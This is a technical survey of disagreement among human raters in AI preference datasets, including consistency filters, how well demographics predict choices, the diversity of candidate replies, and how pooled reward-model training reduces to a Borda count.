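Ghafouri and colleagues selected these 44 cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points. Raters with firm views would have given similar scores both times, so their repeats were excluded. The 2% therefore does not mean that genuine preferences are rare.

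It is harder to establish how often raters are inconsistent. In the main analysis of PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical items (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. In an appendix, the figure is 55% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. PRISM shows up to four replies to each opening prompt, so the larger set probably includes many pairs of different replies to one prompt, which a consistent rater has good reason to score differently. The 20% figure is therefore more useful.

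Even the exact repeats may overstate how inconsistent raters are. PRISM's raters moved a slider without seeing the number it produced, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of scale adds noise. People may also score a reply relative to the others on the screen. Someone can give "Hello" a 50 one day and a 100 the next but prefer the same one of two greetings both times, and most preference tuning uses only that choice.

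### Four tests of consistency

Repeating an item is one of four tests that Ghafouri and colleagues propose:

- Temporal consistency: does the rater give the same answer to the same item later? Failure suggests a non-attitude.
- Framing consistency: does the answer survive a change of wording that leaves the meaning alone? Failure suggests a constructed preference.
- Order consistency: does the rater choose the same output after the two swap places? Failure suggests that the rater is taking shortcuts.
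- Cross-item consistency: does the rater take similar positions on different items that involve the same value? Failure may mean that the rater has no settled position on it.

None of these would reveal that the two colleagues interpret "helpful" differently, because each applies their own reading consistently. Detecting that requires asking people how they understood the question, or checking statistically whether an item works differently in different groups.

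Ghafouri and colleagues tried the framing test on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When two prompts were considered equivalent, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another such request. These percentages may not carry over to other prompts, because the test covered only seven pairs, and a single researcher judged three of them to be equivalent.

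### Does removing inconsistent raters remove minority views?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering the less consistent raters out of PluriHarms flips the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If the excluded ratings were noise, the original labels were wrong for nearly a fifth of prompts, but if they were opinions, the filter removed real disagreement from the data.

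The researchers' measure of inconsistency makes the second reading hard to rule out. PluriHarms has no repeat labels, so they used three language models to sort the prompts into harm themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the rater's scores by the variance expected from a random selection of that rater's scores. They counted a high ratio as inconsistency.

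But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. The measure can therefore penalise raters for drawing distinctions, because a rater who considers one privacy question trivial and another dangerous will have a higher variance within the theme than one who considers all privacy questions dangerous.

Inconsistency is also related to raters' opinions. Raters in the less consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements. It is just as possible that permissive raters look inconsistent on this measure because they accept some sensitive requests and reject others. Either way, the filter removes more permissive people than strict ones.

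The 18.6% figure appears to add two comparisons together. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict. Compared with using all raters, using only the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half flipped it on 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 flips are 11% and all 28 are 18.7%. The effect of removing inconsistent raters alone would therefore be nearer 11%. Removing a random half of the raters would also flip some closely contested prompts.

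Age, gender, ethnicity, education, income, politics and religion predicted very little of the inconsistency in PluriHarms, so the filter is unlikely to remove most members of any one demographic group. However, the analysis included 97 raters and could have missed smaller effects. People who share a minority view, such as the permissive raters, also need not belong to the same demographic group.

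Filters based on true repeat labels would be fairer to minorities. If one rater in five always prefers brisk replies, a repeat-label filter keeps him because he never contradicts himself, while a filter based on agreement with other raters is likely to drop him. NVIDIA's filter is of the second kind, since it keeps only the three labels closest to one another. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues also discarded every pair for which even one rater had chosen "Neither response is valid", the closest thing in the data to an abstention.

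Repeat-label filters are still biased against people with mild preferences. Someone who would choose the warm reply 60% of the time contradicts themselves on 48% of repeats, close to the 50% expected from someone choosing at random. If the developer excludes everyone like this, the remaining raters have stronger views than the original pool, and the disagreement looks more polarised than it was. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth training on.

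Developers can reduce the damage by excluding raters only for contradicting themselves on pairs with an obvious answer. They can keep the labels on contested pairs and use the repeats to estimate how much of the disagreement lasts. Ghafouri and colleagues list as an open question whether any of these filters produces better reward models.

### What four public datasets record

Researchers who can't collect their own labels depend on the information that existing datasets kept. PRISM and Community Alignment were both made to study differences between people, but their strengths are nearly opposite.

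PRISM has the richer information about each rater. Kirk and colleagues asked every participant for six conversations: two on any subject, two about something that mattered to them personally, and two about something controversial in their community. Participants wrote their own prompts and scored the replies to the opening prompt, which came from up to four language models told to use 50 words or fewer. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, offering two replies at each turn. Afterwards, participants rated how much qualities such as factuality and good writing had influenced their choice, and described what an ideal conversation would have been like.

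Two samples of 300 people, one in the UK and one in the US, were meant to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The remaining participants came from studies in 33 other countries. All participants spoke English and worked through the recruitment site Prolific, and the full sample leans towards white, Western and educated people.

Because participants chose their own topics, two people seldom judged the same item. If one group gives lower scores than another, its members may have asked harder questions. Kirk and colleagues partly addressed this by finding participants who happened to ask the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people had asked some version of "Does God exist?" People's preferences still differed in such clusters, but there are too few of them to support precise estimates.

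*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a Meta dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Many people judged the same items, with at least ten raters for each of 2,582 prompts. Raters chose the best of four replies, both to prompts written by the researchers and to their own. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% include the rater's written explanation of the choice. The median rater completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM.

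MultiPref is smaller but records more about each label. *ResponseRank* reports that its 227 raters gave separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, as well as an overall preference. The data also include the time each label took, which some training methods use to estimate how strong the preference was. Researchers can follow individuals across pairs, though many raters labelled too few pairs for that. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) compares how well a rater's own judgements on these three criteria account for their overall choice with how well other raters' judgements do. Only 80 raters had enough labels for this comparison.

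HelpSteer2 includes very little information about who labeled it. Wang and colleagues hired about 1,000 people in the United States through Scale AI, and any two of them rarely judged the same items.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier that links one rater's labels | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Information about the rater | Survey, written values and wishes for AI | Country, age, gender, ethnicity | Expert or ordinary rater | None |
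| Labels per rater | Median of 19 comparisons | Median of 67 comparisons | Average of 184 labels | Can't be counted |
| Raters per item | Usually one | Ten or more on 2,582 prompts | Four | Three to five |
| Way to express no preference | Similar scores | None | Tie | Equal scores |
| Planned repeats | No | No | No | No |
| **Can researchers measure disagreement on an item?** | Rarely | Yes, on shared prompts | Yes | Yes |
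| **Can they compare groups?** | Yes, but the prompts differ | Yes, on shared prompts | Only experts with others | No |
| **Can they learn one person's preferences?** | Yes | Yes | For about 80 people | No |
| **Can they apply the repeat-label rule?** | No | No | No | No |

The last row shows the most serious gap. All four projects paid for tens of thousands of labels or more, but none set aside a few per cent for planned repeats. PRISM's accidental repeats can't make up for this, because few other people scored the same replies.

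Rater identifiers can partly separate lasting differences from noise by linking each person's choices across items. If knowing a person's choices on other items helps a researcher predict their choice on a new one, something about that person persists across items. The improvement in prediction gives only a lower limit on lasting disagreement, because a person may have a firm preference about one pair that their other choices don't predict.

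Collecting several labels per item doesn't help if the training procedure discards them. The *ResponseRank* experiments randomly kept one of MultiPref's four labels for each pair and dropped the ties, to imitate ordinary practice. This removed the disagreement recorded in MultiPref before training began.

### When the candidate outputs are too alike

Raters can reveal a difference in their preferences only if the outputs they compare vary in that respect. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, religious and non-religious raters will choose between them on other grounds, such as length or warmth. Their labels may agree perfectly, and a reward model trained on them will not learn how the two groups differ.

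To find out how common this is, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. They used 60 everyday prompts, on subjects such as travel and writing help. For each prompt, participants saw a balanced reply, two replies that expressed opposite values, and an ordinary reply from the model Llama 3.3. Most prompts tested one of two contrasts that political scientists use to compare cultures: traditional and religious values versus secular and rational ones, or economic and physical security (known as survival values) versus individual self-expression.

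In every country, people's choices varied widely on both contrasts, but when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their average scores fell toward the secular and self-expressive ends. Only 41% of participants had preferences within the models' range.

Researchers usually produce candidate replies by asking a model for several independently, with some randomness in word choice. Averaged across the models, a set of four such replies included at least one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one expressing survival values 30% of the time. Changing the amount of randomness didn't reliably help, because different words can express the same values.

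PRISM contains milder evidence of the same problem. After the first turn, both replies came from one model. Kirk and colleagues found that these replies were more alike in style and content than the first-turn replies, which came from different models, and that participants gave them closer scores.

Community Alignment uses a method called negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of reply makes similar replies less likely to appear in the same set. The researchers did this with one instruction, asking a single model to write several replies at once that should "represent diverse values". In their tests with four replies, the share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one reply expressing survival values rose from 30% to 53%. For the first turn of each conversation in the dataset, three replies came from this method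 and the fourth was an ordinary Llama reply.

The researchers then tested whether the extra variety helps in training. They prepared three sets of candidate replies to PRISM's opening prompts: independent replies from one Llama model, PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and negatively correlated replies from one Llama model. An AI judge based on GPT-4o simulated raters with particular values by always choosing the reply closest to those values, such as traditional values. The researchers tuned Llama models on these choices with DPO and two other methods, and the same judge compared the tuned models with the original ones.

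Models tuned on either set of independent replies won about half the comparisons, so tuning had barely moved them towards the chosen values. Models tuned on negatively correlated replies won roughly 70–90%. One model given the right instruction produced more useful candidate replies than 21 models without it.

Using the same judge for training and testing is reasonable here, because only the candidates changed between conditions. But the AI judge rates replies on one value, while human raters also weigh accuracy, length and tone, so the benefit with human labels could be smaller. The method also works best for differences the developer has thought to ask for. An instruction about values may not produce replies that differ in level of detail, for example, even though verbosity was the most common source of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

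Varied candidates also change what a disagreement rate means. The lasting component $\tau$ is specific to a pair of outputs and a rater pool, so more contrasting outputs can raise it without any change in the raters. A high rate in Community Alignment would show that people differ when they have a real choice of values, but not how often they differ over a deployed model's usual replies.

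## How well group identity predicts a rater's choices

Learning a person's lasting preferences takes many labels, but anyone can state their age, gender and country in under a minute. If those answers predicted which output a rater would choose, developers could adapt models to different people without collecting many labels from each one. Researchers have tested this mostly on ratings of offensive text. Their results appear to conflict, partly because groups can differ clearly on average even when knowing a person's group does little to predict their choices.

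### Group averages and individual choices

Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another choose the warm reply to the panicking speaker. With 1,000 raters in each group, a gap this wide would almost never arise by chance, so a researcher could confidently report that the groups differ.

The gap is much less useful for predicting individuals. The overall vote splits evenly, so a guess made without knowing the group is right 50% of the time. Guessing "warm" for everyone in the first group and "brisk" for everyone in the second raises that to 60%.

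To find the share of variance that the group explains, count a warm choice as 1 and a brisk choice as 0. The variance of all the choices is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The group averages, 0.6 and 0.4, each lie 0.1 from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01. Group identity therefore explains

$$\frac{0.1^2}{0.5 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.01}{0.25} = 4\%$$

of the variance. The other 96% comes from differences among members of the same group, and from individuals who would choose differently on another day.

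Treating a group's average as a fact about each member is called the ecological fallacy, after a 1950 paper by the sociologist William Robinson. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from content moderation. White raters may be more likely on average to label African-American English as toxic, but that doesn't mean every white rater is.

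The 4% explained by group identity may be a small part of the lasting disagreement or all of it. On the scale used earlier for the lasting component, where choices count as +1 and −1, the group averages are +0.2 and −0.2, so the variance between them is 0.04. If the lasting component is 0.8, group identity accounts for a twentieth of it, and better information about each rater could improve predictions a great deal. If the lasting component is only 0.04, group identity accounts for all of it, and no other information about the raters would help. So a weak group effect is not evidence that individual information would work better.

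A group difference can also have no effect on accuracy. If 90% of one group and 70% of the other prefer the warm reply, the best guess for a rater in either group is "warm", so knowing the group doesn't improve accuracy. The gap is still 20 points, and group identity explains about 6% of the variance, slightly more than before. Knowing the group would improve a score based on predicted probabilities.

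### How far groups differ on average

One large set of real preference labels contains group differences. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the UK. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models and picked the better one. The researchers ranked 28 models overall and within each group. On average, a model's rank in an age group was 2.8 places from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK, it came second and tenth in the same age groups.

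Ranks can exaggerate differences between models of similar quality, and many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. Older and younger participants may also have chosen different topics. Petrova and colleagues did not test how well age predicts an individual's choice.

Other comparisons found smaller differences. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) compares persuasiveness rankings across political, age and gender groups. Each age group up to 70 closely reproduced the overall ranking, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.93. Alpha was 0.78 for people over 70, who supplied only 174 labels. Individual judgements still varied, but these differences largely averaged out within each group.

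Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, collected about 23,000 judgements from 550 raters, mostly in the United States and the UK. Each rater read a request for advice and chose between two courses of action, one of which showed more of a trait such as empathy or impulsiveness. One request came from someone who had five minutes left to book a cheap trip to Iceland and had not yet checked their savings. The rates at which men and women chose the action that showed more of the trait differed by at most two percentage points on each of the four traits. The largest gap between age groups was six points, on empathy.

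These rates average over hundreds of scenarios per trait, so opposite differences can cancel out. Suppose women chose the empathetic action 70% of the time in one scenario and 30% in another, while men did the reverse. Both groups would average 50%, although gender would predict choices well in each scenario. The stable rates therefore rule out a general tendency for one gender to favour empathetic advice, but men and women could still disagree over particular situations.

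*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, reports that group identity influences ratings most clearly in socially charged tasks, while its effects are inconsistent in tasks such as judging sentiment or the similarity of two words. Even on values, groups overlap heavily. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found wide variation within each of the five countries they studied, so nationality alone would be a poor guide to which reply someone wanted.

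In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) analysed labels from a dataset in which six people judged whether each tweet was sexist. In their abstract, they attribute 8% of the variance to demographics. But that 8% is all the variance left after differences between tweets account for 92%, and it includes residual error, so demographics explain at most 8%. Most of the total variance isn't disagreement, because raters tend to agree that some tweets are sexist and others are not. Demographics could therefore explain a larger share of the disagreement alone.

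### One toxicity dataset, four results

Four teams tested how well they could predict individual raters' choices, using a dataset that Deepak Kumar and colleagues published in 2021. The dataset contains 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated the toxicity of each comment from 0 to 4, and each person rated about 20 comments. The raters also answered questions about their background and their experience of online abuse.

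In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues found that adding group identity to a model did not improve its predictions of individual raters' toxicity labels. They used 111,780 labels from 5,002 raters. In their baseline, a shared language model read each comment, and a separate final layer for each rater predicted whether that person would call it toxic. They then inserted a layer shared by everyone in the same group, such as all women. As a control, they shuffled the raters among the groups, so the model kept the extra layers but they no longer matched real groups.

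The measure of performance was macro-averaged F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives the toxic and non-toxic classes equal weight. For women, the baseline scored 62.23 out of 100, the model with the true groups 62.25 and the model with shuffled groups 62.41. No difference was statistically significant for any of the four attributes tested: gender, age, education and sexual orientation.

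The baseline had already learned from each rater's own labels, so this experiment tested whether group identity adds anything to those labels. Group identity could still help when a developer has no previous labels from a rater.

In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) started with a model that had no information about the rater. They then added a short description of the rater, such as a white woman aged 55–64 with a bachelor's degree who is politically independent, and trained the model to predict that person's rating. They also tried adding raters' survey answers about which sites they used, whether they had seen toxic comments and whether they considered such comments a problem.

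| Information added to the comment | Average error on the 0–4 scale |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Rater identifier | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |

Demographics cut the error by about 10%, and adding survey answers brought the reduction to 22%. With race alone the error stayed at 0.88, and with gender alone it rose to 1.0. Knowing a rater's gender shouldn't make predictions worse, so the rise suggests that something other than the information provided affected the model's performance. The rise is also larger than the 0.09 improvement from the full set of demographics, so the exact size of that improvement is uncertain.

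Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) argue in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* that the 2023 experiment with group layers failed because single attributes are too coarse and 20 labels are too few to train a separate layer for each rater. They combined attributes such as education, politics, age, gender and race into one learned vector per rater. Training moved two raters' vectors closer together when the raters gave a comment the same label and further apart when they disagreed. The model's F1 on toxicity was 0.645, compared with 0.543 for a model with a layer per rater. On a separate hate speech dataset, the scores were 0.725 and 0.608.

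The advantage over reading the text alone is smaller than it appears from these numbers. When Zhang and Çöltekin used the language model RoBERTa to read the comments, a text-only model scored 0.613 on toxicity and 0.702 on hate speech, while the version with attributes scored 0.645 and 0.710. The hate speech gap is well within the variation between training runs. The toxicity gap may not be due entirely to attributes either, because the text-only model was trained on majority labels and the other on individual ones.

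*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on half of the raters and tested it only on the other half, using different kinds of information about each person to predict their ratings. On the toxicity data, demographics gave a small, non-significant improvement, while examples of the rater's own earlier ratings gave a significant one.

### Attributes that work as identifiers

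The difference between familiar and new raters explains much of the conflict. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested both cases on five datasets, in which 2,614 people in the United States gave 147,297 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. They trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating from the text alone, or from the text with the rater's attributes (age, gender, race and education), an identifier or both. They ran each version 30 times to separate small effects from chance.

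When the model was tested on new texts judged by raters it had seen in training, demographic attributes improved predictions slightly on all five tasks. Rater identifiers improved them much more, and attributes added almost nothing once the model had the identifier. Neither helped noticeably with new raters. Identifiers couldn't help there because the model had never seen them before. But if the model had learned how, say, older women tend to judge politeness, attributes should have improved its predictions for older women who were new to it.

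Orlikowski and colleagues compared two sets of raters the model had seen in training to find out what it had learned instead. One set had combinations of attributes that nobody else in the test shared, and the other had very common combinations. Attributes helped most for the raters with unique combinations and gave no consistent gain for those with common ones. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman aged 40–44 with a college degree, that description identifies her, so the model can learn her habits from her training labels without learning anything about Hispanic women in general.

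Such unique combinations arise easily, because two genders, eight age bands, three races and three levels of education already make 144 combinations, and three of the five tasks had fewer than 300 raters.

Some of the drop in error to 0.69 on the toxicity data may also have come from recognising individual raters. Fleisig and colleagues divided their data by comment, so nearly every test rater had probably also appeared in training. More than 91% of the full sets of demographic and survey answers each belonged to only one person.

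However, rater identifiers didn't help in Fleisig and colleagues' own experiments, which seems to count against this explanation. They suggest that a language model makes poor use of a number with no meaning, and results from a different kind of model support this. They note that on the same dataset, the *Jury Learning* system of Gordon and colleagues (2022) had an error of 0.81 with demographics and 0.61 when identifiers were added. Identifiers may have worked in the 2025 experiments because Llama 3 is a much larger model than the one Fleisig and colleagues used, and because it was given at least twice as many labels per rater.

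The table compares the five experiments. The first four rows refer to the toxicity data.

| Experiment | Attributes | Test raters | Compared with | Effect of attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlikowski and colleagues, 2023 | One at a time | Familiar | A layer for each rater | No significant gain |
| Fleisig and colleagues | Combined | Probably almost all familiar | Text alone | Error fell from 0.88 to 0.79 |
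| Zhang and Çöltekin | Combined | Mostly familiar | Text alone, with RoBERTa | F1 rose from 0.613 to 0.645 |
| Sorensen and colleagues | Combined | New | Text alone | Small, not significant |
| Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025 | Combined | Familiar, then new | Text alone | Small gain, then almost none |

None of the reported gains comes from a test on new raters alone. A developer who hopes to serve users by group needs such tests, because most users will never have rated anything.

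Politics is the main exception. Sorensen and colleagues also predicted answers to a survey of American public opinion, and found that political affiliation was highly predictive even for new people. When they clustered respondents by the values their answers implied, without using demographics, one cluster was almost entirely conservative and another mostly liberal. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, by contrast, the clusters cut across every demographic group. Those raters differed mainly in how sensitive they were to offensive content in general.

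### Asking a model to imagine the group

Developers can also use group labels without any training, by telling a language model to judge as a member of a group would. This method relies on whatever the model already associates with that group. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested it in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, using 23 open-weight models to predict ratings of intimacy, offensiveness and politeness. For each text, they compared the predicted spread of ratings with the real spread among raters from the group.

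Adding a profile moved predictions towards the real ratings of majority groups and away from those of minority groups. This effect was strongest for offensiveness, where combining two attributes made the harm worse. In one example, four women rated the same comment: two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one called it very offensive. When told to answer as a woman, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and almost none on the two highest ratings.

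*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that adding more demographic attributes can lower agreement with human raters. One method in *PRISM-X* also uses demographic fields, including age, education and marital status.

### From toxicity ratings to preference pairs

Most of these prediction experiments concern ratings of a single text, while preference tuning uses choices between two outputs. The difference affects how much rater information can help. Suppose rater $i$ gives output $y$ the rating

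$$s_i(y) = q(y) + b_i + d_i(y),$$

where $q(y)$ is the part all raters share, $b_i$ is the rater's general strictness and $d_i(y)$ is their particular reaction to this output. The difference between two ratings is

$$s_i(A) - s_i(B) = q(A) - q(B) + d_i(A) - d_i(B).$$

A model that learns that one rater calls everything offensive will predict that person's ratings much better, but not which of two outputs they prefer, because strictness affects both outputs equally and cancels out in the comparison. The same is true of a group that is stricter on average. Raters in the chatbot safety data differed mainly in overall sensitivity, so gains on rating tasks may shrink considerably on preference pairs, whether the model uses rater identifiers or attributes.

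The lesson about testing still applies to reward models, many of which have the same architecture as the model in *Beyond Demographics*. If developers add rater attributes to a reward model and test it on raters from its training data, it can appear to have learned about groups when it has learned about individuals.

There is little direct evidence on preference pairs. Sorensen and colleagues included PRISM, comparing each participant's favourite opening reply with the next highest rated. They had only about 8,000 choices from 1,400 people, or roughly six each, and warn that the results are noisy. The clusters they found in PRISM separated people who like simple answers from those who like comprehensive ones, a difference that the standard demographic questions don't cover. Petrova and colleagues have released their much larger set of comparisons, which could support a better test.

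### When to record group identity

Even when group identity barely helps predict an individual's choice, it can determine which reply a whole rater pool prefers. In the earlier example, 60% of one group and 40% of the other prefer the warm reply. If the first group supplies 90% of the raters, the pool prefers the warm reply by 58% to 42%. If that group makes up 30% of the users, 46% of users prefer it. A reward model trained on the pool would score the warm reply higher, although most users prefer the other one. Developers can detect and correct this mismatch only if they record who the raters are. Petrova and colleagues did so and adjusted their overall ranking to match census data.

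Checking coverage also requires enough labels from each group, preferably on the same items. In Zhang and Çöltekin's hate speech test, non-binary raters supplied 64 of the 10,359 labels. A percentage based on so few labels has a margin of error of about 12 points, and those raters may have received unusually easy or difficult comments. Zhang and Çöltekin recommend giving all raters a shared set of items that includes disputed cases.

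Recording group identity is also worthwhile when the topic concerns the group. LGBTQ raters, for example, tend to find homophobic content more toxic than other raters do. Fleisig and colleagues built a second model to predict which group a comment targeted, then predicted the ratings of raters from that group. Using demographics and survey answers reduced the error from 0.89 to 0.73 for individual members' ratings and from 0.76 to 0.59 for the group's average rating. A developer could use such predictions to find comments on which the people affected probably disagree with the majority, and then collect ratings from more of those people.

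Group identity may be the only information available about a new rater, but it soon becomes less useful as the rater makes choices. Suppose 60% of a group belong to a camp that chooses warm replies 90% of the time, while everyone else chooses them 10% of the time. If only the group is known, the probability that a member will choose the warm reply is 58%. Now suppose a person's group is unknown and the population is split evenly between the two camps. If that person chose the warm reply in one similar comparison, the probability that they will do so again is 82%. A single past choice is less informative when people are inconsistent. If each camp chose its preferred kind of reply only 60% of the time, knowing the group or the past choice would give the same probability, 52%.

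These benefits come with a privacy risk, because a combination of attributes that lets a model identify a rater may let other people identify them too. Developers can often ask fewer questions. Fleisig and colleagues got the same accuracy from three items as from their full demographic questionnaire: race, social media use, and whether the rater thought toxic posts were a problem.

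## Combining conflicting labels into one reward

Training on pooled labels gives each output a single score even when raters disagree, so it works as a kind of voting rule. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that developers often adopt this rule without examining it because it is built into the loss function.

### Keeping every label or taking the majority

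When three raters choose the warm reply and one chooses the brisk reply, keeping all four labels puts the scores 1.10 apart, as before. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent systems use the majority vote instead. The training data then contain only a label for the warm reply, just as they would after a 4–0 vote. With only that label, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap gets, from 0.29 at a gap of 1.10 to 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. Training therefore widens the gap until the model's own limits, a penalty on large scores, the influence of other examples or the end of training stops it.

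Majority labels also amplify chance results. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of the share of $m$ raters who prefer one response as $p(1-p)/m$, where $p$ is the share in the whole population. If the population splits evenly, the share among four raters has a standard error of 25 percentage points, and 62.5% of four-rater panels will vote 3–1 or 4–0, producing a majority label for a preference the population doesn't have.

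Suppose 60% of people prefer the warm reply on each of many similar prompts. If the developer keeps every label, about 60% of the labels favour warm replies. If the developer takes the majority of each panel of four and drops the ties, 73% of the remaining majority labels favour warm replies, and larger panels would push that figure towards 100%. Keeping one random label per panel, as the *ResponseRank* experiments did, also gives about 60%, but with more noise than keeping every label.

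### The Borda theorem

On a single pair, both procedures give the higher score to the output that most raters prefer. *Differential Voting* (2026) distinguishes this case from scoring many outputs, where the usual loss no longer follows the majority preference.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what it follows instead. They studied hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is one example. If there are $n$ outputs for a prompt, and $p(y,z)$ is the chance that a random rater prefers $y$ to $z$, the Borda count of $y$ is

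$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{z \ne y} p(y,z).$$

One theorem shows that pooled training scores one output above another exactly when the first has the higher Borda count. The theorem assumes that labels are unlimited, every pair of outputs is compared equally often, and the reward model can give each output any score.

The proof uses the pushes that labels exert on scores. At the lowest loss, the pushes on each output's score cancel out, so that

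$$\sum_{z \ne y} \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \sum_{z \ne y} p(y,z).$$

The left side is the number of wins predicted from the scores when $y$ is compared once with every other output, and the right side is the number it actually wins on average. If we also compare each output with itself and count that as half a win, the predicted total becomes the same increasing function of the score for every output. An output that wins more often therefore has a higher score.

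The earlier example in which half the raters were indifferent among three outputs illustrates the theorem. The pool preferred the first output to the second 69% of the time and to the third 74% of the time. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores predict 65% and 78%. Both predictions are wrong, but their average, 71.5%, is the first output's true Borda count.

The equation is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, who assumed that preferences follow one Bradley–Terry model. The later work showed that the ranking result holds even when that assumption is false.

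The theorem describes real reward models only approximately, because they use the same parameters for all prompts and so can't set each score independently. In a small synthetic test, Siththaranjan and colleagues used outputs numbered from 0 to 1. Outputs below 0.8 were worth their own number to every rater. Outputs above 0.8 were worth twice their number to half the raters and nothing to the rest. The average reward therefore rose across the whole range, but the learned scores closely followed the Borda count, which drops sharply at 0.8.

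Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the Borda count and the average reward produce the same ranking even when raters disagree, as long as individual deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every output. The rankings can differ when some outputs divide raters more than others do.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose 60% of raters prefer output A by 3 points and 40% prefer output B by 10. These points measure a person's own reward, the score that a Bradley–Terry model of that person's choices alone would give. A rater in the first group chooses A 95% of the time, and a rater in the second almost never does. Across the pool, A wins

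$$0.6 \times \sigma(3) + 0.4 \times \sigma(-10) \approx 0.57,$$

or about 57% of comparisons. But A's average reward is lower than B's, because $0.6 \times 3 - 0.4 \times 10 = -2.2$. Pooled training puts A 0.29 points ahead, although B is 2.2 points ahead on average.

The strength of the minority's preference barely affects the result, because people who already choose B nearly every time can't add many more votes by preferring it more strongly. If the minority preferred B by 3 points instead of 10, A would win 59% of comparisons.

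Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical case where this would matter. A company trains a chatbot on feedback from students applying to college, most of whom come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The change makes replies slightly better for the majority and much worse for students who need the grant to afford college.

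### Three kinds of reader

With three outputs, pooled training can favour one that nobody strongly wants. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups of readers. One group strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium ones. The table shows each group's rewards and the resulting Borda counts.

| Summary | First type | Second type | Third type | Average reward | Borda count |
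|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

The medium summary wins despite having the lowest average reward, because it gets votes from both groups of readers. Those who want a long summary prefer medium to short, and those who want a short one prefer medium to long.

The medium summary leads by only about 0.01 in score here. But the lead grows if readers make fewer mistakes, so better quality control would make this problem worse. If every reader always chose the summary they valued more, medium would win two thirds of its comparisons against each alternative, and its score would be 0.69 higher than theirs. With the penalty strength $\beta$ set at 0.1, the fully tuned policy would then multiply the odds of a medium summary against a short one by about 1,000.

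### How the choice of comparisons changes the winner

An output's Borda count also depends on which other outputs it is compared with. Shirali and colleagues give another example with two equally large groups of raters and three replies.

| Reply | First group | Second group | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Reply B beats reply A in 50.2% of comparisons. But A beats reply C 57% of the time, while B beats C only 52% of the time, so each comparison with C helps A more. If A and B are equally common among the sampled replies, B has the higher Borda count when C makes up 2% of the sample, but A has the higher count when C makes up 4%. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more labels in the same proportions wouldn't restore B's lead.

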